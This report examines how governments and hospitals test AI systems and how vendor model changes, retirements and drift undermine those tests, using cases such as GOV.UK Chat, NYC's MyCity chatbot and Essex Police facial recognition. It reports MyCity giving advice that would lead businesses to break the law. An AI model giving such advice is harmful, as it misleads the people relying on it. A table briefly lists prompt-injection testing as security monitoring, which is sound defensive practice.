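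In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of the broader clauses, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it is the only one of the seven hosts that discloses the numerical precision of its models.

These terms are less of a problem for a city testing its own benefits chatbot, since the city isn't building a rival product. OpenAI even advises customers who are changing models to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs. Researchers who publish comparisons take a greater risk, and buyers lose useful evidence if they decide not to test. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing in the public interest.

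Technical changes can also interfere with testing. The border-input test for hidden changes, as published, needs a temperature of zero, so it will not work on Claude 4.7 and later models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, those models return an error if a customer sets a temperature other than the default, and the API version of 21 October 2026 removes the setting.

### Notice before retirement

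Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of six firms: OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI. Each passage received one of seven codes, such as "notice period" or "a different model returned under the same name". Facchini was the only coder and had help from a language model, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The coding covers only explicit statements, and the source of each one is listed.

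The firms' stated minimum notice for standard models ranged from none to six months. The table compares these minimums with what happened to particular models and adds dates from the vendors' own pages. The last column gives the time from the model's release, or the date in its name, to its shutdown or removal.

| Model and seller | Stated minimum notice | Notice given | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
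| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | 6 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral | 6 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google | None | 3.5 months | 16 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google | None | Changelog entry on the day | 8 weeks |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not recorded | 9 months |

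Facchini could compare a promise with practice for only two of the audited models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411, and in both cases the vendor gave half the stated notice. OpenAI announced GPT-4.1's retirement on 14 October 2026 and set the shutdown for 14 January 2027. Its policy allows a shorter period when "safety or compliance concerns" require one, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the exception or broke its policy. A poster on OpenAI's community forum described the shutdown in a thread title as "without required notice".

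Two cases are too few to conclude that vendors usually fall short. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. Anthropic's page lists eleven retirement announcements since September 2024, and by its dates all gave at least 60 days. The six most recent gave 60 to 62 days, so customers should plan on getting only the minimum.

Vendors can also change the policies themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI's three-month minimum notice period covered only specialised variants of its standard models, but by November it also covered image-generation models. On 10 November, OpenAI gave one of these, gpt-image-2, exactly three months' notice, whereas it had given the image models deprecated in June about six. By November, OpenAI had also removed its promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" if safety or compliance forced an earlier retirement. Vendors sometimes move retirement dates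 in the buyer's favour. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that Google postponed one retirement from October 2026 to March 2027.

Vendors also differ in how they handle requests for a model once it is retired. Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, so the buyer finds out at once. Google announced in its changelog on 8 October 2026 that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A chatbot using the old name would have kept answering, but with a different model.

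Before retiring a model, OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using it. If a contractor holds the account, the email may never reach the city. OpenAI has also added an optional shutdown date to the model information in its API, so a customer's software can check for one.

### What the notice leaves out

These policies cover retirement, which is product drift, but provide no warning of version drift. Facchini found that OpenAI acknowledges changing its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can alter the same model's output, but does not give dates. Mistral warns that customers who use an alias may experience changes without notice. Anthropic says that unexpected differences under a fixed model name most likely come from an update to the surrounding infrastructure.

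Notice of retirement doesn't cover temporary withdrawals either. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

The contracts promise even less than the documentation. Facchini found no clause that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model, and every contract lets the vendor change or discontinue the service. Google may discontinue an API at any time without liability. A customer may leave if OpenAI materially reduces the service's functionality. Anthropic's 60-day commitment appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, which allow termination on 30 days' notice. Facchini examined only public terms, and a large buyer may be able to negotiate better ones.

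### Notice compared with pilots and contracts

Every notice period in Facchini's study is shorter than a year, but buyers and regulators often treat a test result as current for that long. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of an automated hiring tool for up to a year.

A city that starts a three-month pilot on the day a model is released and then signs a one-year contract needs the model to remain available for 15 months. Four of the seven models in the table stayed available that long or are scheduled to. Claude Opus 4.1 would have been retired three months before the contract ended, and DeepSeek V3.1 would have left Together AI's standard service about halfway through it. Gemini 3.7 Flash would not have lasted through the pilot. None of the seven would have lasted through a two-year contract. Most buyers start some time after a model's release, which leaves them even less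 time before it is shut down.

Anthropic publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, the date is one year later. A buyer starting a pilot can learn more from these dates than from the 60-day minimum.

When a vendor announces a model's retirement, the customer has until the retirement date to test the replacement, rewrite the prompt and get approval. A city whose pilot took three months could repeat it within OpenAI's standard six months, but with Anthropic's 60 days it would need a shorter test prepared in advance.

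The test may depend on a service that the vendor is closing. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would shut down its Evals platform, which customers used to run tests, and its store of reusable prompts. A city that kept its regression set and system prompt in those services had to move both to preserve its record of the pilot.

### Why vendors retire and change models

Anthropic's main reason for retiring models is cost. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. The company repeated this reason in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, after retiring that model in January 2026. OpenAI has cited declining use of older models, better reliability and an easier choice for developers, and it describes its newer models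 as safer and more capable.

These reasons are plausible, since every model in service takes up computing capacity that a newer one could use. But neither company publishes figures, so a buyer can't judge what another six months of support would cost. Bedrock's longer dates show that a model can sometimes stay in service after its developer has stopped offering it.

Vendors also have reasons to change a model while keeping its name. Facchini argues that competition on capability and cost gives them a constant incentive to do so. Some changes fix faults or add safety filters, and a vendor may not want to delay those for a notice period. Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist stricter disclosure rules, which would raise their costs and limit their freedom to update models.

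Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to migrate and prevents researchers from comparing it with other models. It has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again. Until it does, a city can't use those weights to repeat its pilot. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team.

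## Case reports from government, policing and hospitals

A few public bodies that bought AI systems have published enough of their records for outsiders to compare the system they tested with the one they used. In some cases, the pilot missed mistakes that the system made from the start, and a better pilot would have caught them. In others, the system worked well enough in testing but got worse when something changed, which calls for a new test. Asking whether the system would have made the same mistake on the last day of the pilot helps tell the two apart.

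### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers users' questions using the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, which built it, ran three pilots with outside users between 2023 and 2025, each with a different language model.

In late 2023, the Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to a chatbot pilot. Its post *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that experts found the chatbot's answers less accurate than a government website needs. Some users trusted the answers too readily because of the GOV.UK name. The post described the chatbot only as "OpenAI powered", and the exact model was named when a reader asked in the comments.

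The next pilot began in November 2024 on pages for businesses. By then, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS had added safety filters, and experts from the tax authority, HMRC, were scoring answers. By July 2025, GDS had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, and that autumn it tested the chatbot inside its phone app. In October 2025, a minister confirmed the change of vendor in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025).

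| Stage | Language model | Users | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Invited members of the public | 1,000 invitations |
| From November 2024 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Visitors to business pages | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Testers of the iPhone app | 641 users, 2,670 questions |
| From 26 March 2026 | A Claude model | Anyone with the app | Over 7,800 users and 15,000 questions by mid-May |

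*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in the latest. The post credits both the team's own work and better models. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because so much changed at once. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes a new way of splitting pages into passages, a ranking that favours current and relevant pages, a rewritten prompt and a step that sorts questions by type before answering them. GDS also replaced the embedding model, and the users were different people with different questions.

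User ratings barely moved over the same period. In 2023, nearly 70 per cent of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent. The pilot figures match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses that GDS analysed, so their margin of error is 13 or 14 points either way, which is too wide to show whether people liked the third version better than the first.

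The accuracy score may also leave out questions that the chatbot didn't answer. The chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent accuracy score covers only those answers, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. A new model or filter that refused more questions could raise the accuracy score while lowering the share of people who got help.

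To catch such trade-offs, GDS wants each change to improve at least one of six qualities, including accuracy, completeness and answer rate, without harming the others. Its testing program, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs stored questions through one component at a time and compares the output with the expected result.

One of the engineers' dated notes on technical decisions, *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), records that in July 2025, between the second and third pilots, they replaced the software library that sends requests to Claude. The old one made it hard to reuse the fixed part of a prompt across requests. Few buyers would think of this as a change to their AI system, though a mistake in that code could affect every answer.

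The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and monitored its performance for seven weeks before the official launch. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. Buyers should want this comparison because it comes from the fielded system, but the post gives no score, so readers can't check how close the match was.

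It is also hard to tell which model the public is using. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record from DSIT (GDS's parent ministry), gives full identifiers for the Claude snapshot and the embedding model in the app pilot. In June 2026, after the launch, the record still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people. The user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), mentions only the model "used on Claude", Anthropic's own chatbot. The exact model is therefore on record for a test with 641 users but not for the public service. The two may well use the same model, but GDS designed the system to take new models as they come out, so this isn't certain.

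The documents change even when the model stays the same. The search index holds about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages, and the system updates it whenever staff publish or edit a page. This keeps the answers current but makes an old test hard to repeat exactly.

In its 2023 pilot, GDS found that the answers weren't accurate enough. It changed the system and tested it again before releasing it to everyone.

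### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City put its MyCity chatbot online in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules. In March 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that following its advice would lead businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also couldn't state the minimum wage correctly.

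The chatbot also told businesses that they could refuse cash, which a city law enacted in 2020 forbids. The law was about three years old when the chatbot launched, so a later change in the rules can't explain the mistake. The reporting doesn't link the errors to a new model or prompt. They were most likely there from the start, and a short list of test questions about well-known local laws would probably have exposed them.

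Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, according to the Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city then added warnings, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025 it extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general.

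The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not give consistently accurate answers. The city had therefore widened the chatbot's scope before making it reliable on its original subject. The technology office disputed the audit's findings on project management and contracts, which covered the whole MyCity programme.

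In early 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, shut the chatbot down to save money. A member of his transition team had read the newsrooms' reports and suggested the cut. By 4 February, the chatbot's page carried a notice that its "beta test has ended". A pilot is supposed to end in a decision, but this one ran for about 28 months before that decision came, and the public used the chatbot the whole time.

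The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted several of President Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election. Within two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, though it still debunked other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. It isn't possible to tell from the answers alone whether a new prompt or a new filter caused the change, but a test result from the chatbot's first day would have been outdated by the third.

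### The Bridges judgment

British police forces have a legal reason to know what their face recognition software does. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal decided Cardiff resident Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police over its use of cameras that scan faces in public. One of his successful arguments rested on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

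The court found that the force broke the law because it had never tried to verify, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable, but it did not excuse the force, because a public body can't hand its equality duty to a supplier.

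The court did not decide what a force must do when a supplier updates its algorithm. But courts treat the equality duty as continuing, so a force that relied on a test of an old version would have a weak case that it had met the duty if the new version behaved differently.

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later tested their facial recognition systems with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, the forces already knew from American tests that the algorithm was good, and wanted to know how it performed in police use. NPL tested live cameras, searches of stored images and checks that an officer starts on the spot. The live system used NEC's Neoface V4, according to Computer Weekly.

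### Essex Police and another company's test

Essex Police started using live facial recognition in October 2023. Cameras on vans compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alert officers to possible matches. The force chose software from the Israeli company Corsight, so NPL's tests of NEC's algorithm did not cover it.

Essex Police used NPL's results anyway. In its assessment of how the cameras would affect different groups, the force promised to set the match threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alerts equally rare for everyone. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NEC tests.

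Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. The same threshold isn't equivalent in different companies' software because each company has its own scale. Suppose images of two different people score 0.6 or higher once in 6,000 comparisons with one algorithm and once in 600 with another. A police force that switched from the first to the second and kept its threshold at 0.6 would get ten times as many false alerts, and they might fall more heavily on some groups than others.

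The assessment did cite one test of a Corsight algorithm, Corsight_003, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) carried out in June 2022. But the assessment's claim about low bias came from the supplier, as Computer Weekly notes. NPL later tested a product called Apollo 4, and it's unclear from the names alone whether that product contains the algorithm NIST tested.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports a single false match in 383,356 match attempts, made during 38 early street deployments up to February 2025. This count doesn't show how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed, because officers usually don't know that those people walked past.

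Researchers at the University of Cambridge recruited nearly 200 people to test how often the cameras missed someone on the watchlist during a real deployment. The system identified only about half of the volunteers on the watchlist, and it identified black people more often than other groups, according to Vibe 107.6, a local radio station. The force paused its deployments and now believes that an algorithm update has corrected the problem.

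Big Brother Watch says it warned the force almost a year earlier about its failure to check the algorithm's accuracy, and that the cameras had since scanned 2.5 million people. Essex Police (2026) presents the Cambridge study and a separate one by NPL as tests the force itself chose to commission, based on national police guidance and case law. Both accounts can be true, since the force did commission tests, but only after it had begun using the cameras.

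In a study published in March, 29 months after the first deployment, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) identified the version it evaluated as Apollo 4. The system recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have and raised a false alert for 0.017 per cent of other faces, with 18,000 images on the watchlist. Black men were the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

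It is not clear why the system recognised half of its targets in one study and 89 per cent in the other. The versions, settings, cameras or crowds may have differed. Essex Police describes both as studies of the algorithm it used, which is too vague to establish that they tested the same software. If the corrective update came after NPL's test, the 89 per cent is the result for the version with the problem.

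Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement of no false matches in 353,000 scans. (It connects the pause with an audit by the data protection regulator the previous August, whereas Vibe 107.6 connects it with the Cambridge study.)

That result is too good to fit NPL's figure. At NPL's rate, 353,000 faces should produce about 60 false alerts:

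$$353{,}000 \times 0.00017 \approx 60$$

Chance can't explain the difference between 60 and zero. The force may have used much shorter watchlists, which give each passer-by fewer chances of a false match. With 1,000 images instead of 18,000, the expected number would fall to three or four. The company may also have counted only the alerts that officers acted on. Or the force may have set a higher threshold, which would also make the system miss more people on the watchlist. NPL's 89 per cent may therefore not apply to these deployments, even if they used the exact version NPL tested.

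The force now has far more evidence than it had in 2023. A revised equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists the Cambridge and NPL studies, an academic review and several kinds of certification. Some of the certifications have little to do with accuracy. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and another standard on the list concerns medical images for 3D printing.

The legal mandate for the cameras, also published by Essex Police (2026), opens with a table of every version of the document since October 2023, with dates and the reason for each change. A similar table for the algorithm, its threshold and its watchlists would be a simpler and more helpful record, because it would show which deployments each test covers.

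The mismatch existed before the first deployment, so drift did not cause it. A pilot of Corsight's software with volunteers, like the Cambridge study, could have found the problem in 2023.

### Breast-screening software and new scanner settings

A clearer example of a later change comes from hospitals, where the change was in a machine used alongside the AI system. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial AI product on three years of breast X-rays from a regional screening service in the UK. The AI scores each woman's images, and a woman whose score passes a threshold would return for more tests. The researchers used past records, so the AI did not affect anyone's care.

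With the threshold fixed in advance, the AI would have recalled 48 per cent of the women, compared with the 5 per cent recalled by the service's own staff. A local pilot would find this problem at once, because the threshold didn't suit the site from the first day. Adjusting the threshold brought the rate down to 13 per cent.

The researchers also found that the AI's recall rate roughly tripled partway through the records, after an upgrade to the software on the X-ray machines. The upgrade changed the images the AI received, though the AI itself stayed the same. A hospital that ran its pilot before the upgrade would have had good results, and afterwards about three times as many women to call back.

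The remedy was a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray machine's software. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening staff had found. The AI's vendor might not know that a hospital has upgraded its scanners, so the hospital can't rely on the vendor to warn it.

A larger study of a different product had a similar problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated version 1.2 of Google's system, first on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The AI caught 54.1 per cent of cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. Both figures are low because they include cancers that came to light later, during 39 months of follow-up. The AI correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of women without cancer, slightly below the first reader's 95.2 per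 cent.

The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, again without letting it influence care. It worked technically, but the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. Because the test was silent, they found the problem before it could affect a patient. A buyer who had read only the first results might have switched the system on with the old threshold.

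Fewer studies compare one version of a screening AI with the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one such study, cites only one earlier comparison, in which the newer version found more cancers than human readers did. Even an improved version can change the scores and make a hospital's old threshold unsuitable.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals use it. Many hospitals adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

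Outside researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (Wong and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). Its AUC, the chance that it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

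*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences in method probably account for part of that range. The model scores each patient repeatedly during a stay. Some researchers evaluate it using each patient's highest score, while others evaluate every prediction separately, and the two methods can give different results for the same model.

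Drift in the model can't explain the poor results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a formula with fixed coefficients, so the same data always produced the same score. The weakness was already there when hospitals installed the model, and a trial on their own past records would have revealed it.

The same fixed formula ran into a different problem in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off because it was raising too many false alerts (Finlayson et al., 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital. A good pilot in 2019 could not have prevented the problem, but a running count of alerts could reveal it.

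Epic released a second version in November 2022 that kept the product's purpose but replaced nearly everything else. The new model combines many small decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data, using a formal definition of sepsis. In Facchini's terms, this is product drift. It makes the old studies, favourable or not, nearly useless as evidence about the new model.

The new version seems better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays across four health systems. The lowest of these is about equal to the highest AUC for version 1, though the comparison is loose because the hospitals and methods differed.

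The researchers still found a heavy burden of alerts, most of them for patients who did not develop sepsis. Even a model that ranks patients well can produce mostly false alerts, because most patients don't develop sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model flags 40 of them along with a tenth of the other 950. Staff would then get 135 alerts, 95 of them false.

Local training makes it harder for hospitals to learn from each other's results. Four health systems that use version 2 each have their own model, built by the same method, so a fifth hospital can't be sure that its model will score within the published range. The researchers advise each hospital to validate the model locally, and results differed enough between the four systems to justify the effort. Retraining the local model would create another version to test.

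### What trial reports must say about versions

A clinical trial is the most careful kind of pilot, but it can take a year or more, and a vendor may update its product in that time. Trials of AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, are especially likely to face this problem. Researchers ran a randomised trial of one such tool, from the company Abridge, at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that the hospitals used the tool as a hosted service and had bought the licences for clinical use regardless of the trial.

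The researchers couldn't give the tool to every clinician at once, so the trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This design handles many practical problems well, but an update partway through would complicate the results. Suppose groups start in January, March and May, and the vendor releases a new version in April. The January group would use the old version for three months and then the new one, while the May group would use only the new one. The measured benefit would be an average across both versions, but a hospital buying the tool afterwards would get only one.

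The Wisconsin researchers followed SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for AI trial plans. An international group of researchers issued its companion for published results, CONSORT-AI, in 2020. CONSORT-AI requires a report to state which version of the algorithm the trial used. Its explanatory notes add that the report should say whether earlier studies tested the same version, whether the version changed during the trial and, if so, what changed and why. Readers need all of this information to tell whether the evidence for a product applies to the version on sale.

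DECIDE-AI (2022) covers smaller, earlier studies in which clinicians first use an AI system with real patients. These studies resemble a buyer's pilot more closely than a large trial does. Developers often adjust a system at this stage. Under the checklist, they may do so, but researchers should report each change, with its timing, its reason and any difference in outcomes afterwards. This includes changes to the hardware the AI system runs on, but that wording might not cover an upgrade to a separate scanner, like the one in the British breast-screening records.

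Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines*, checked 65 trials. The median trial reported 90 per cent of the items that applied to it. But trials consistently left out a few items, including the version of the algorithm and whether others could get access to the AI or its code. A hospital that reads such a report can't tell whether the vendor is offering it the system from the trial or a later one.

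Journals could require researchers to report the AI system's version, which would take almost no effort if they had recorded it at the time of the trial. Three of the 52 journals that published these trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

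## Surveys and interviews with the organisations that buy AI

Surveys and interviews reach more ordinary buyers than case reports, which cover the few whose systems attracted researchers, journalists or auditors. In the largest survey, most American hospitals that use predictive AI said they monitor it after installation. But neither that survey nor the main interview study of city governments included a question about whether buyers retest a system when its version changes.

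### What "monitoring" can mean

The invented city could truthfully say it monitors its benefits chatbot if it reran the pilot's 1,000 questions after every change, tracked how often the chatbot refuses to answer, or kept an inbox for complaints. Rerunning the questions would reveal the new errors in month 2, when the alias moved to a newer model. The refusal count would probably jump in month 9, when the vendor added its filter, but it might not change in month 2. The inbox depends on residents noticing bad advice, and someone told the wrong savings limit usually has no reason to doubt it.

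All three count as monitoring under the definition in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The report defines monitoring as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation, so measurements taken during a live pilot qualify. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are invented.

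| Category | What it measures | Example for the city's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Rerunning the pilot's questions |
| Operational | Whether the service stays reliable | Counting outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Asking residents whether they understood the answers |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Trying to make the chatbot ignore its instructions |
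| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Checking how long it keeps personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Tracking whether fewer eligible people claim benefits |

A buyer could do five of these six well and still miss a drop in accuracy after a model change.

### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys hospitals about information technology, with funding from the US health department. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers that 2,253 hospitals gave between April and September 2024, a response rate of 51 per cent. The analysis excludes federal hospitals and covers predictive AI, such as models that score a patient's risk of sepsis. It found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI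 within their electronic records.

The table shows how many of those users had checked their models on their own data.

| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3 per cent of hospitals said they monitored none of their models, which is what remains after the 79 and 18 per cent in the bottom row. Nearly every hospital that knew the answer said yes, which suggests that the question was easy to say yes to.

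The survey's wording supports this. It asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated with its own data for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". It did not define the phrase or mention updates, versions or frequency. Hospitals could not count the vendor's results, because the question specified their own data. But a hospital that checked the first version of Epic's sepsis model once, a month after installation, and now runs the second could truthfully count the model as evaluated.

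Rates also varied widely between hospitals. Among hospitals in a larger group, 62 per cent reported monitoring after installation, compared with 38 per cent of independent hospitals. These figures appear to count only hospitals that monitor all or most of their models. For-profit hospitals reported the highest rates, with 83 per cent for accuracy, 83 per cent for bias and 81 per cent for monitoring. The similarity of these numbers may mean that a few chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals, in which case the survey contains fewer independent answers than its sample size suggests.

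Responsibility for these checks is often shared. Three quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. IT staff, who seem most likely to see a vendor's update notice, were accountable in only 41 per cent of hospitals.

Results from the same survey can also differ quite a lot depending on how researchers count. MedTech Dive, citing a study in *Health Affairs*, reported that 61 per cent of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 evaluated them. Chang and colleagues report that 80 per cent checked the accuracy of at least a few of their models that year, and 63 per cent checked all or most of them.

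None of these figures cover generative AI, which produces text such as draft notes and is the kind of AI most exposed to the vendor changes described earlier. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5 per cent of hospitals had it in their records system in 2024 and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year.

The American Hospital Association's 2026 survey form (2026) has a separate question on evaluating generative AI. It also defines monitoring as monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact", so a hospital can less easily count a record of outages as monitoring. For some tools, hospitals must say whether the tool is in routine use rather than just in a pilot. But the form still has no question about testing after an update, so the new results won't show whether hospitals do this either.

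Many hospitals may also lack a suitable place to run such tests. In a survey covered by *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026), 93 per cent of health systems had deployed AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. A hospital can test without one, so this doesn't contradict the 79 per cent, but it makes routine re-testing at most hospitals less likely. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that health organisations have also asked the US health department for help with evaluating AI tools.

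### What city employees describe

No survey of comparable size covers local government. The closest evidence is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers asked them to describe their jobs, talk through an example of buying AI and explain what they found difficult. Interviewees mentioned monitoring, but the paper doesn't separate re-testing after an update from other checks.

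Vendors often supplied no performance evaluations after deployment. Four of the 19 employees described evaluating systems themselves, while seven thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job. Staff in one city wanted to know whether a gunshot detection system was still effective. The vendor gave them no results or advice on how to measure this, so they developed their own metrics. Another employee preferred independent testing because a vendor might report only its favourable results.

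Some employees also said that vendors had added AI features, under existing contracts, to products their cities had already bought. Two said that vendors had refused to let their cities opt out, and six had struggled to switch off AI features built into software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the new AI notetaker. In these cases, the city had never piloted the AI, because the product had none when the city bought it.

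A city also can't re-test a tool it doesn't know about. In some of the cities, staff could buy cheap AI tools with a government payment card, or sign up for free ones, without telling the IT department. An annual survey sent to that department would miss those tools.

Johnson and colleagues found their first four cities through professional contacts, who introduced them to others. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part, and large cities are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but four out of 19 is not a reliable estimate of the share of American cities that test their own systems. Small towns with fewer technical staff probably test less.

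### The Veterans Affairs inspection

An inspector can compare what managers say with an organisation's records. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public health service, which its Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigates. The OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots that staff may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Inspectors interviewed leaders and read internal documents between October 2025 and February 2026.

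VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the output. But of 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a dedicated note-taking tool that did much the same job. Federal rules required testing before deployment and ongoing monitoring for that tool because VA classed it as "high-impact", but these requirements did not apply to the chatbots because VA had not classed them that way.

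The inspectors then searched for any mention of AI in VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found none. This is weak evidence that the chatbots caused no harm, because VA could not identify records written with AI and the reporting form had no category for AI. Staff might file a wrong dose under medication errors without knowing that a chatbot had drafted the note.

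In this review, monitoring mostly meant finding and reporting errors. The inspectors recommended adding AI risks to the existing safety programmes and considering whether the safeguards for Ambient AI Scribe should also apply to the chatbots. VA accepted both recommendations and agreed in principle with a third, on defining which clinical uses are allowed. The target date for all three is April 2027. VA's plans include performance assessments before deployment and "ongoing monitoring", but don't commit it to re-testing when a model changes.

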